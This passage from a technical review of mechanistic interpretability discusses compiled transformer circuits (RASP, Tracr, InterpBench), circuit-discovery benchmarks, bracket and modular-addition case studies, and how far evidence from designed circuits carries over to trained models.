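$$M' = Q M Q^T, \qquad N' = Q N Q^T.$$

Since $Q^T Q = I$, every score stays the same, and the head adds $Q o_i$ instead of $o_i$. If we also rotate the next layer's weights, neither the function nor the algorithm changes.

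The numbers look very different, however. For example, the standard 8-by-8 Hadamard matrix, divided by $\sqrt{8}$, is orthogonal and turns the second token's finished column from

$$(1, 1 \mid 0, 1, 0 \mid 1, 2, 2) \quad \text{into} \quad (2.83, -0.71, -0.71, 0, -0.71, 0, 1.41, 0.71).$$

The column still contains the three inner products, but they no longer have their own coordinates. With a random $Q$, all 64 entries of $M'$ are nonzero. They average 0.25 on the diagonal and are typically about 0.15 in magnitude elsewhere, so a person looking at the matrix would not see that the head compares two numbers.

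An analyst with a computer could still recover a lot. Rotation does not change eigenvalues, so $M'$ has two equal to 1 and six equal to 0. A symmetric matrix with these eigenvalues is a projection, so the head must compare tokens by the exact inner product of some two-dimensional part of their columns. $N'$ has three singular values of 1 and five of 0, so it copies three numbers without rescaling them. Three products are also zero, as they were before the rotation:

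$$N'M' = 0, \qquad M'N' = 0, \qquad N'N' = 0.$$

The head therefore does not copy the data it compares, and it writes only to a subspace that neither its scores nor its values read from. So the columns split into three orthogonal blocks, with 2 dimensions for data, 3 for position and 3 for workspace.

The weights do not determine the axes inside each block, because the nonzero singular values are all equal. Activations help identify the axes for the codes, because the position part of the columns takes the same three perpendicular values on every prompt, and $N'$ shows which workspace direction belongs to each. Nothing in the head reveals the original data axes, because inner products are the same whichever perpendicular axes describe the data.

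A change of basis that also stretches the columns would hide more, because it would change the eigenvalues of $M$. It would not change how many of them are positive, negative or zero, so the analyst could still tell that the scores form a Gram matrix of two-dimensional data.

| Property | Original head | Rotated head |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known algorithm | Yes | Yes |
| Meaning of coordinates | Stated for each one | Stated only for directions, and only if the notes include $Q$ |
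| Readable weights | Yes, by eye | The subspaces and their roles, by matrix algebra |
| Predictable interventions | On coordinates, subspaces or the whole head | On subspaces or the whole head |

Tests that act on whole heads give the same results before and after the rotation, as do some gradient-based estimates. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, estimate how one component's contribution to another's input affects the loss. They take the inner product of the contributed vector and the gradient of the loss with respect to that input. A change of basis alters both vectors but leaves their inner product the same. Tidy coordinates therefore help a person read the weights but make no difference to methods that measure the effects of whole components.

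### Matching tokens in two lines of code

A designer can also write the algorithm first and have a compiler produce the weights. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. A RASP program works with sequences, which hold one value per token, and selectors, which hold a true or false value for every pair of tokens.

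- Elementwise operations change each value separately, as feed-forward layers do.
- `select` builds a selector by testing a condition on every pair of tokens, and corresponds to a head's attention pattern.
- `aggregate` gives each token the average of the values it selects, and corresponds to the head's output.
- `selector_width` counts how many tokens each token selects.

Two lines are enough to count how often each token occurs:

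```
same_tok = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
hist = selector_width(same_tok)
```

On the letters of "hello", `hist` is 1, 1, 2, 2, 1.

The selector in the first line is a Gram matrix. If each letter has a one-hot code, the inner product of two codes is 1 when the letters are equal and 0 otherwise:

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

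The second line adds up each row. A linear head with $M = I$ on the codes and a constant value of 1 would do the same.

Many other selectors are not Gram matrices. For example, the selector for "all tokens up to this one" is not symmetric, as a Gram matrix must be. If every token selects itself, a selector is a Gram matrix only when the tokens divide into groups and each token selects its own group. This is because a diagonal of ones makes all the vectors unit vectors, and two unit vectors with inner product 1 are equal. So if one token selects a second and the second selects a third, the first must also select the third.

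A RASP program also gives a number of layers and heads that should be enough for its task. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of the predicted sizes on eight tasks, and the best of four runs reached at least 99.5 percent accuracy on seven of them. But the trained attention fully matched the program on only one task, counting tokens in text that begins with a marker. On sorting, networks with one layer fewer than the program still averaged 99.0 percent, apparently by counting how often each symbol occurred. An algorithm that solves a task may therefore not be the one a trained network uses. Networks that were also trained to reproduce the program's attention patterns learned similar patterns on three of the harder tasks.

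### Compiling the program by hand

RASP, as first published, did not produce concrete weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduces a compiler that turns RASP programs into weights for transformers with softmax attention. The compiler gives each variable its own block of the residual stream, using a one-hot code for a categorical variable and a single coordinate for a numerical one.

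For the counting program, the token columns need four coordinates for the letters h, e, l and o, one that flags a special start token, and one that always equals 1. Following Tracr's recipe gives

$$M = 100 \begin{pmatrix} I_4 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The identity block compares letters. The 1 in the last row gives the start token the same score as a match, whatever the query. For the first "l" in "hello", the start token and the two l's score 100 and the other letters score 0. Softmax gives each of these three tokens a weight of one third, with an error below $10^{-43}$.

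The value matrix reads the start flag, so the head writes ⅓. In general, the head writes $u = 1/(1+w)$ for a token that selects $w$ tokens besides the start token, including itself, and a feed-forward layer then computes $1/u - 1 = w$. Yan and colleagues use the same formula to recover row sums from the weight of a dummy token. The feed-forward layer only has to be correct at the few values that can occur, so Tracr can build it as a lookup table.

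The start token makes the complete $M$ asymmetric, but the letter block still produces a Gram matrix. For selectors that may match nothing, Tracr instead gives the start token a score of 50, so tokens attend to it only if they have no match.

Tracr restricts the language so that each selector corresponds to one head. For instance, a program cannot combine two selectors with "or". Adding their query-key matrices gives scores of 0, 1 or 2 before scaling, and softmax puts nearly all the weight on the 2s, which computes "and". Lindner and colleagues prove that no query-key matrix computes "or" for selectors in general when the variables are in separate blocks. A programmer can work around this limit by first forming pairs of variables in a feed-forward layer. Lindner and colleagues chose not to automate that step, partly because it would break the match between selectors and heads.

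### Compressing a compiled model

Tracr reserves a variable's coordinates in every layer, even in layers that don't use them. To see what happens when variables have to share space, Lindner and colleagues placed one learned matrix $W$ between the compiled stream of $D$ coordinates and a smaller stream of $d$. They trained only $W$, keeping the final output and the output of every layer close to those of the original compiled model.

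Lindner and colleagues' first test used a program that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". The compiled model has 14 coordinates, but six were enough for essentially the same accuracy. To study the eight-coordinate version, they computed the inner products between the directions that $W$ assigns to the 14 original variables. These inner products again form a Gram matrix, whose off-diagonal entries show which variables overlap.

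The variables the algorithm needs (the code for "x", a flag that marks each "x", and the running fraction) mostly kept their own directions. The codes for the other letters disappeared. The position codes shared overlapping directions. This is called superposition, and it lets a network store more features than it has dimensions. The flag and the code for "x" also overlapped somewhat, presumably because they carry almost the same information. Lindner and colleagues could identify all this only because they knew what the 14 original coordinates meant.

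A second program, which sorts numbers without duplicates, lost more of its structure. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed around 0.8. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to one variable, each number's target position. The compiled model stores this position as a one-hot code, but the compressed model seems to store it as a single number.

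The model departed from the design notes while still giving the right answers, even though its layers had not changed and training had explicitly rewarded a match at each of them. The program may describe the model's steps at a coarse level, but the notes are now wrong about how the model represents a key variable, so they can no longer serve as an exact answer key.

### Models trained to contain a known circuit

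The circuit in a compiled model is known in advance, so researchers can check whether a circuit-finding method recovers it. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) argues that compiled models are too unlike trained ones for this purpose. A compiled model's weights and activations are mostly zeros, it has no features in superposition, and its task uses only a small share of the activations. Compression does not solve the problem, because components that are entirely zero remain.

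*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, which works backwards from a model's output and tries removing each connection between components. It removes a connection by replacing the information passing along it with what a different prompt would have produced. If the output changes by less than a threshold, ACDC leaves the connection out.

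ACDC did poorly on two Tracr models, but it recovered both circuits perfectly at any positive threshold when Conmy and colleagues switched to replacing activations with zeros. This is probably because unused parts of a compiled model already output zero, so replacing their outputs with zeros has no effect. That success would not carry over to trained models, whose unused parts rarely output zero. Lindner and colleagues had warned that methods might exploit such features of compiled models, including the tidy axes, which they suggest hiding with a rotation. They call tests on compiled models "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

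Gupta and colleagues keep the answer key but let training choose the weights. They start from a compiled circuit and train a larger transformer, with up to four heads per layer, to carry it out. Some of its heads and feed-forward layers correspond to parts of the compiled circuit, and the rest should do nothing relevant. The training has three goals:

1. The model gives the right answers.
2. When the same part of both models takes its activation from a second input, both give the same answer. In the counting program, if the head's output on "hello" is replaced by its output on "hhllo", the first token's answer must change from 1 to 2.
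3. When a part outside the circuit takes its activation from a second input, the answer stays the same.

Gupta and colleagues added the third goal to an existing method that had let parts outside the circuit affect the output. The resulting benchmark, InterpBench, has 86 models, 85 from Tracr programs and one from a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small.

These models have two of the four properties: their algorithm is known, and interventions on whole components have predictable effects. Their coordinates have no stated meanings and their weights are not readable, so they are poorly suited to studying weights by reading them, but they are well suited to testing automated methods.

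Gupta and colleagues found that the weights of their InterpBench models resemble those from ordinary training. For one task, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, was 0.16 between the weights of their model and those of an ordinary one, compared with 6.87 for the Tracr model. Comparing histograms of weights is a weak test of realism, though, because rotating a compiled model would also fill in many of its zeros. A better test is to remove the components that ACDC rejects and measure how much accuracy falls. The losses in InterpBench models were closer to those in ordinary models than the losses in Tracr models were.

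InterpBench answers only part of the objection. Each model performs a single task, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves too few features for superposition.

Which components appear to belong to the circuit also depends on the kind of intervention. Replacing the activations of components outside the circuit with those from a second input, as in training, had almost no effect on the output. Replacing them with averages, one component at a time, also had almost no effect, but replacing them with zeros often changed the output. In a model that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, zeroing a typical outside component changed the output 75 percent of the time.

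When Gupta and colleagues replaced all the outside components at once, even with averages, the model for the fraction of "x" gave answers that were wrong by more than 0.1 about 71 percent of the time, on a scale from 0 to 1. The training may explain this, because for these models it intervened on one outside component at a time and did not prevent several from jointly affecting the answer. For 69 models added later, Gupta and colleagues intervened on a random half of the outside components at each step.

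### How the discovery methods scored

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on the 16 main models by the area under the ROC curve. This is the chance that a method ranks a random connection from the true circuit above a random connection from outside it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Besides ACDC, they tested these methods:

- Subnetwork probing learns which parts can be switched off without changing the output. One version switches off components and another switches off connections.
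- Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once.
- EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) improves the estimate by averaging gradients along a path between two activations.

The effect size in the table is the chance that ACDC's score on a random model is higher than the other method's score on a random model.

| Method compared with ACDC | Effect size | p-value |
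| --- | --- | --- |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 0.54 | 0.028 |
| EAP | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.10 |

ACDC clearly beat EAP and the component version of subnetwork probing. Its lead over the connection version is doubtful, because the effect is tiny and a p-value of 0.028 is weak evidence among ten pairwise comparisons. (The p-values fit a paired test on the 16 models, not the unpaired test that the paper names. A paired test can detect small differences if they are consistent.)

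Plain EAP may have done badly because of how Gupta and colleagues trained the models. They noticed that gradients were very small, possibly because training continued until the models passed every intervention test. Small gradients would make a method that relies on gradients at a single point less accurate, so EAP's low score may not apply to language models. ACDC generally found circuits more easily in the original Tracr models than in their InterpBench counterparts, which supports the view that compiled models are an easy test.

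Conmy and colleagues had earlier found little difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing, but they mostly judged the methods against circuits that people had found by hand in trained models, and such circuits can be wrong. When Gupta and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, some components outside the published circuit had larger effects than some inside it.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that a variant of EAP-IG has the best average performance on MIB, a later benchmark that includes trained language models. When the correct circuit is unknown, researchers often test whether a proposed circuit alone reproduces the model's behaviour after they overwrite everything else. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a toolkit for such tests, warns that the choice of replacement values can reverse the ranking of methods.

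### Later tests with known circuits

Training a network to contain a chosen circuit seems to be difficult. Tan and colleagues tried to extend InterpBench with 30 programs from TracrBench, a collection of RASP programs generated with language models, but only eight made it into the benchmark. For 21 of the others, the trained model failed to reproduce the program's behaviour, and the remaining program did not compile in time.

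They also found much less variety in InterpBench than its size suggests, and excluded 48 of its models because their circuits duplicated those of eight others. Many InterpBench programs apply one function to each token separately, such as squaring it or taking its sine. These tasks do not require attention, so a method's success on them is not evidence that it can find heads that compare tokens.

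Tan and colleagues used the remaining models to test a different approach, a graph neural network, which passes information between connected parts of a graph. They trained it on 25 models with known circuits and used it to find the circuits in 16 others. Its median score was 0.946, compared with 0.926 when they removed the links that let connections exchange information. A second method, which needs no known circuits for training, reached 0.950. With only 16 test models and half of the first method's scores between 0.84 and 0.98, these differences are too small to rank the methods.

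A correct list of connections doesn't determine which algorithm a circuit carries out, because more than one algorithm can fit the same circuit. Different circuits can also carry out the same algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) therefore tests whether two models share an algorithm without first identifying it. Sun and Toneva wrote six RASP algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count duplicates. For each algorithm, they used the InterpBench method to train 100 models with different sizes and weights.

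They then compared the models' internal representations, ignoring differences that a linear map could remove, so a rotated circuit would count as the same as the original. Their measure is near 1 if the representations do not distinguish two groups of models, and near 0 if they separate the groups completely. The measure was high for models with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, and fell to 0.01 between sorting and counting.

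The measure thus detects degrees of similarity between algorithms without using readable coordinates. But the models in each group had learned to imitate the same compiled circuit, including its intermediate steps, so their representations may be more alike than those of networks that learn the same algorithm independently.

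## What a designed circuit shows about a trained one

Researchers who design a circuit usually hope to learn something about trained models. They seldom write out the argument that connects the two, but it tends to run as follows:

1. There are weights with which a transformer runs algorithm A.
2. Training can reach such weights.
3. The trained model behaves as A does.
4. Therefore the trained model runs A.

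The conclusion does not follow from the premises, because a different algorithm could satisfy them too. The premises can still make the conclusion likely. How likely depends on how many other algorithms fit the same facts and whether anyone has looked for evidence that would distinguish them from A.

### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that a large random transformer almost certainly contains a close copy of any given smaller one. Setting some of the random weights to zero, and leaving the rest unchanged, makes its outputs nearly equal to the small transformer's. If the small transformer has $L$ layers and its weight matrices are not too large, a random one with $4L$ layers and somewhat greater width is enough. So a proof that suitable weights exist is very weak evidence about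 which algorithm training will produce.

Some existence proofs also rely on weights that training is unlikely to produce. For example, the Interaction Lemma uses a constant that grows with the square of the prompt length.

Training a single linear attention layer on a regression task provably reaches the designed weights. For most other designs, the evidence is only experimental, and the results can depend on the random seed. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) trained ten copies of one model to count from one number to another, such as continuing "14, 19" with the numbers from 14 to 19. A short program exists for this task, but only one of the ten still counted reliably on sequences two to three times as long as those in training.

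### Predicting brackets without comparing them

A Dyck language consists of strings of correctly nested brackets of several types. It includes "[()]" but not "([)]". The textbook way to process such a string is to keep a stack, adding each opening bracket and removing it when its matching closing bracket appears. A transformer could imitate this with a head that attends to the most recent unmatched opening bracket. Earlier researchers had designed such heads and reported similar attention patterns in trained models.

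Wen and colleagues asked what a model needs to predict brackets perfectly at any sequence length when the nesting depth is bounded. They assumed two layers, with the first giving each token column only its bracket's type and depth. A matched pair has no effect on which brackets may come next, so the second layer has to ignore it. If each pair left even a small trace in the head's output, enough pairs would outweigh the contribution of the unmatched bracket. Because layer normalisation fixes the vector's total length, that contribution would then shrink towards zero.

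The two brackets of a pair therefore have to cancel. If every token contributes something to the output, cancellation requires

$$(q - q')^T M\, (k_{\text{open}} - k_{\text{close}}) = 0$$

for every matching pair of keys and any two closing brackets $q$ and $q'$ acting as queries. In other words, the difference between the scores of an opening bracket and its partner must be the same for all these queries. With suitable codes for type and depth and a large enough feed-forward layer, this condition is also sufficient.

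Many query-key matrices satisfy it, including $M = 0$, which makes a token attend equally to everything before it. To see how this can work, give an opening bracket of type $t$ at depth $d$ the value $v_{t,d}$, and give its partner the value $-v_{t,d}$. After "[()", the values add up to

$$v_{[,1} + v_{(,2} - v_{(,2} = v_{[,1}.$$

The feed-forward layer can detect from this sum that a square bracket is still open. The head takes no inner products between tokens, because the values supply all the information needed. Someone who knew only the stack design and saw perfect predictions would draw the wrong conclusion about how this head works.

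Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head per layer on two types of bracket, nested up to four deep, in strings of fewer than 28 tokens. All the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97 percent accuracy, but most of the attention patterns did not look like a stack. The patterns also varied greatly between random seeds. On one test string, the average squared distance between two models' patterns was 2.20 with position encodings and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. One model's pattern was therefore a poor guide to another's, though the individual patterns were not necessarily random. Fixing the first layer to give one-hot codes for type and depth reduced the distance to 0.24.

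The models had not learned any exact algorithm, because they did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 tokens. The more a model violated the cancellation condition, the worse it tended to do. Wen and colleagues then added a training penalty for changing the output when matched pairs appear in front of a string. The penalty reduced the violations and improved accuracy on long strings. Their theory was therefore useful for trained models, but it predicted a relation between scores, not a particular attention pattern.

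### Two ways to add on a clock

Even perfect accuracy can hide a difference in method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add whole numbers modulo 59, which means that the count starts again from 0 after 58. Many of the networks represented each number $a$ as a point on a circle,

$$E_a = (\cos wa, \sin wa), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{59},$$

for some whole number $k$. They then used one of two algorithms to combine the points.

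The Clock algorithm adds the angles. It multiplies coordinates of $E_a$ and $E_b$ to obtain the cosine and sine of $w(a+b)$, and gives each possible answer $c$ the score

$$\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. Their midpoint lies on a line through the centre of the circle, and the direction of this line determines the sum. To find the direction, a network needs only absolute values, which ReLUs can supply. The resulting score is approximately

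$$\Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\, \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which also equals $\sqrt{(1 + E_a \cdot E_b)/2}$. So the correct answer gets a high score only if the inner product of the two inputs is not too close to −1.

On a 12-hour clock, 0 + 1 and 10 + 3 both give 1. The Clock algorithm gives this answer a score of 1 in both cases. The Pizza algorithm gives it 0.97 for 0 + 1 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, because 10 and 3 are almost opposite each other. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, as is the midpoint between 2 and 8, so the algorithm cannot distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. Trained networks reduce this problem by using several circles with different values of $k$. In one Pizza network, accuracy was 32.8 percent with one circle, 91.4 percent with three, and 100 percent with the complete network.

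Because Clock and Pizza networks can both reach perfect accuracy, Zhong and colleagues needed other tests to separate them:

- **Gradients.** A Pizza network depends on $E_a$ and $E_b$ only through their sum, so a small change to either has the same effect. The similarity of the two gradients was 99 percent in a typical Pizza network and 33 percent in a typical Clock network.
- **Scores of correct answers.** These should vary with $a - b$ in a Pizza network but not in a Clock network. On a scale from 0 for complete dependence to 1 for none, the same two networks had values of 0.17 and 0.85.
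- **Fit to the formulas.** With one circle isolated, the Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance in the Pizza network's scores, and the Clock formula explained 75 percent.

Which algorithm a network learned depended on its architecture. Zhong and colleagues mixed learned attention with constant attention in different proportions. Networks tended to learn Pizza when attention was mostly constant and Clock when it was mostly learned. This makes sense because the Clock algorithm needs products, which attention computes easily. Wider networks needed a larger share of learned attention before they tended to learn Clock.

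Most of the successful networks used neither algorithm. Of the one-layer transformers that solved the task, 34 percent represented numbers on circles, as did 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers. The others used different representations, which Zhong and colleagues did not analyse in detail.

Whether Clock and Pizza count as different algorithms depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of an approximate Chinese remainder theorem, the rule for recovering a number from its remainders when divided by several different numbers. In a Pizza network from Zhong and colleagues' study, a neuron that responded strongly to one number also responded to numbers about four steps away. Groups of neurons with different spacings each contributed to the answer, as they did in a Clock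 network.

This shared description may well be correct, but it predicts less. Because it applies to both networks, it cannot explain why nearly opposite numbers are hard for only one of them. A claim that a trained model "runs A" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which details of A the model is supposed to share.

### How many explanations pass the tests

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) looks systematically for competing explanations of networks small enough for a computer to list their possible circuits. The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be written as "either input but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and these formulas have different intermediate steps.

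Méloux and colleagues first searched the network for circuits, parts that still compute XOR after the rest is deleted, and found 85. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to assign a logic gate to every neuron so that the neuron's activations agreed with the gate's values. They found an average of about 536 such assignments per circuit.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate formulas and looking for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. A mapping from steps to neurons passed if replacing those neurons' activations with ones from another input always changed the output as the formula predicted. In the same network, 159 mappings passed, including some for each formula.

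No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. As the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. The median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700 over the same range.

A researcher would probably be less uncertain about a larger model than these numbers suggest. Many of the circuits may differ only in whether they include a connection that hardly matters. XOR also has just four input combinations (plus noise), so an intervention test can check few distinct cases. Consistent with this, the number of explanations fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, although it stopped falling after about four gates. But in a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve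 the problem, because one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject an otherwise good explanation.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if the purpose is to predict or control the model. That is reasonable for some uses, but not for inferring how a trained circuit works from a designed one. If two incompatible algorithms pass the same test, passing it is not evidence for one over the other.

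A model may also use different mechanisms for different examples of one task, in which case it has no single algorithm for that task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found on variants of the same task can share few connections, and that a circuit found on one variant can fail to reproduce the model's behaviour on another. The GPT-2 circuits that varied with the order of two names are a similar case.

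### Four levels of evidence

The evidence that a trained model runs a designed algorithm can be ranked roughly by how many alternatives it excludes.

| Evidence | Example of what it can miss |
| --- | --- |
| Equal outputs on ordinary inputs | Clock and Pizza networks both add perfectly |
| Equal outputs on unusual inputs | Uniform and uneven attention can both predict brackets perfectly at every length |
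| Equal responses to interventions | Two different formulas for XOR pass every test in the same network |
| Equal weights, apart from changes of basis | One matrix can match while the rest of the model does something else |

Trying unusual inputs is often the easiest way to improve on an ordinary accuracy test. Testing on longer strings was enough to show that bracket models with 97 percent accuracy had not learned an exact rule. But unusual inputs cannot distinguish between two algorithms that compute the same function, so a researcher has to look inside the model to tell which one it uses.

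Interventions do this, but their results depend on how finely the researcher divides the model and on which inputs supply the replacement activations. Researchers also still need to test unusual inputs, because a model can respond as predicted to every intervention on short prompts and fail on long ones.

Comparing weights is the most demanding test, provided it covers the whole model. Wen and colleagues show that pruning the same random network can produce two transformers that compute different functions but are identical in any one chosen weight matrix. A query-key product close to the identity is therefore evidence that a head compares tokens, but the other weights determine what the model does with the comparison.

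The conclusion also doesn't require equal weights. Two models can run the same algorithm even if their weights don't match, for example because their heads are in different layers or they have different numbers of heads.

The evidence that a trained model implements the designed circuit is unusually complete for the single linear head trained on regression, because its outputs, its failures on larger inputs and its rescaled weights all match those of the designed head. For the networks trained on Gaussian kernel regression, the evidence consists only of their predictions, which several algorithms would also produce.

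### Programs extracted from trained transformers

Huang and colleagues have some of the best evidence that trained transformers can run short, readable algorithms. Their method reverses the work of a compiler such as Tracr. It rewrites an ordinary trained transformer as an equivalent program in a version of RASP, then simplifies the program.

The rewriting removes the arbitrary axes of the residual stream. Before the first layer, the column of token $i$ is

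$$h_i = E t_i + P s_i,$$

where $t_i$ and $s_i$ are one-hot codes for the token's identity and position, and $E$ and $P$ now stand for the learned embedding matrices. A head's score then splits into four terms:

$$h_i^T M h_j = t_i^T (E^T M E)\, t_j + t_i^T (E^T M P)\, s_j + s_i^T (P^T M E)\, t_j + s_i^T (P^T M P)\, s_j.$$

Each matrix in brackets is a table of scores between tokens, between positions, or between tokens and positions. Rotating the stream changes $E$, $P$ and $M$ together but leaves these tables unchanged. If $E^T M E$ is the identity matrix, the head checks whether two tokens are equal. In later layers, the tables also include the output-value matrices of the heads that the information has passed through, as in the combined matrix of an induction head and a previous-token head.

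The translation is exact only if a fixed linear map can replace each layer normalisation. The resulting program is also far too long to read, because every path through the model gets its own variable. For a model with four layers of four heads, it has 16,201,616 lines.

Huang and colleagues therefore simplify it in stages. They learn which lines they can delete without changing the model's predictions much, then try to replace the remaining tables and feed-forward functions with simple ones from a library, such as an identity matrix. They count the extraction as successful if the program's predictions exactly match the model's on at least 90 percent of inputs. For finding the most frequent letter in a string, the 16-million-line program and the 56-line program of a one-layer model both shrank to three lines.

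Several of the extracted programs are close to known designs:

- **Copying a list without repeats.** The program consists of a previous-token head and an induction head, whose score table is an identity matrix.
- **Sorting numbers.** The scores are highest for numbers slightly larger than the current one. This table is not symmetric, so it cannot be a Gram matrix.
- **Checking brackets of one type, nested at most four deep.** Uniform attention measures the proportions of opening and closing brackets, and a feed-forward layer compares them. A closing bracket is allowed if there have been more opening ones, and the string may end if the numbers are equal.

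Like the uniform-attention solution that Wen and colleagues had described, the bracket program needs no stack and no comparison between tokens. Models for depths 2 and 12 used more complicated versions, which gave unequal attention to opening and closing brackets.

Whether the method worked was closely related to whether the model could handle inputs longer than those it was trained on. Huang and colleagues trained models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. The table counts a model as generalising if it was at least 90 percent accurate on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens.

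| Task type | Generalising models: programs found | Other models: programs found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithmic tasks, such as copying and sorting | 13 of 13 | 0 of 18 |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 9 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

The perfect separation on algorithmic tasks rests on fewer independent cases than it seems to, because ten of the 18 failures are checkpoints from partway through two training runs. Huang and colleagues also trained ten models with different seeds on each of eight algorithmic tasks, and there the match between generalising and yielding a program was less exact. Of the 80 models, 56 generalised and 56 yielded programs, but each group included at least three models that the other did not.

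A model may have a simple algorithm even when extraction fails. The five generalising language models for which extraction failed were all perfectly accurate at every length tested. The method failed on them because it could not replace their layer normalisation with a linear map without changing their predictions. Huang and colleagues also took six models that were nearly perfect on short inputs but poor on long ones, and tried to extract programs that had to match them only on the short inputs. This worked for three of the six, but the programs did not match the models on longer inputs, so they could not explain the models' errors there.

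A successful extraction is strong evidence, since the program is derived from the model's weights and matches the model on long inputs. But it doesn't prove that no other program would pass. Different pruning settings can give different programs, though Huang and colleagues found these were often similar. A program can also meet the 90 percent threshold and still be wrong about a particular kind of input. The models are small, with at most four layers and one task each. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be written as a short program, but suggest that parts of one might be.

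### Different circuits with the same algorithm

Program extraction also helps with the problem of multiple circuits. On the most-frequent-letter task, the ten models with different seeds had seven different circuits after pruning, but all ten gave the same program. The program omits which head or layer carries out each step, which removes some of the differences among circuits. On the task of copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring tokens repeats, seven models still gave four different programs.

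The measure that Sun and Toneva tested on hand-written algorithms can also compare models whose algorithms are unknown. They make variants of each model by changing only components outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm unchanged. They then count how often a model's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other model. The score is near 1 if this happens about half the time and 0 if it always happens.

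Sun and Toneva applied this test to GPT-2 and Pythia models on the indirect-object task, for which earlier studies had found different circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If the scores reflect shared algorithms, a researcher could study Pythia-160M and apply the explanation to a model with 2.8 billion parameters.

Models in one family share their training data and much of their architecture, which could make their representations similar even if their algorithms differ. The test on hand-written algorithms is better controlled, because the models in each group had different architectures. The method also needs a correct circuit to start from, since changing a component that matters could alter the algorithm. A high score shows only that two models are alike, so it can support the conclusion that a trained model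 runs a designed algorithm only if the other model implements that design.

### Sparse weights and hand-written replacements

Another approach is to train models whose weights are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a model's weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed everything the model did not need for a given simple task. The circuits that remained often had parts with recognisable meanings and few connections between them, but the sparsity made the models less capable. These circuits show that training can produce readable mechanisms under a sparsity constraint. An ordinary model trained without that constraint may solve the same task differently.

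The most direct way to compare a designed circuit with a trained one is to put the design into the trained model. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata and colleagues did this with the neurons that detect curves in an image-recognition network. They worked out how the network builds these neurons, wrote weights for the same job by hand, and replaced the trained detectors with the hand-written ones. Huang and colleagues similarly replaced a learned score table with an identity matrix and checked that the predictions stayed the same.

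Replacing a trained part with a designed one tests the design with the inputs the part normally receives and the later layers that use its output. The result means little unless removing the part clearly worsens the network's performance, because almost any substitute will work if the network barely uses the part. Even then, a successful replacement shows only that the design is sufficient for that role. The trained part may work differently or have other roles.

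The same experiment would work for heads that match tokens by inner product. In a duplicate-token head, for example, a researcher could replace the query-key matrix with a multiple of the identity on the directions that represent token identity, and leave the output-value matrix unchanged. If the head only checks for equal tokens, the model should behave the same after the replacement, both on ordinary text and on random sequences with repeats, and should do clearly worse when the head is removed. In GPT-2 small, several heads write the same signal, so the researcher would have to replace or remove them together.
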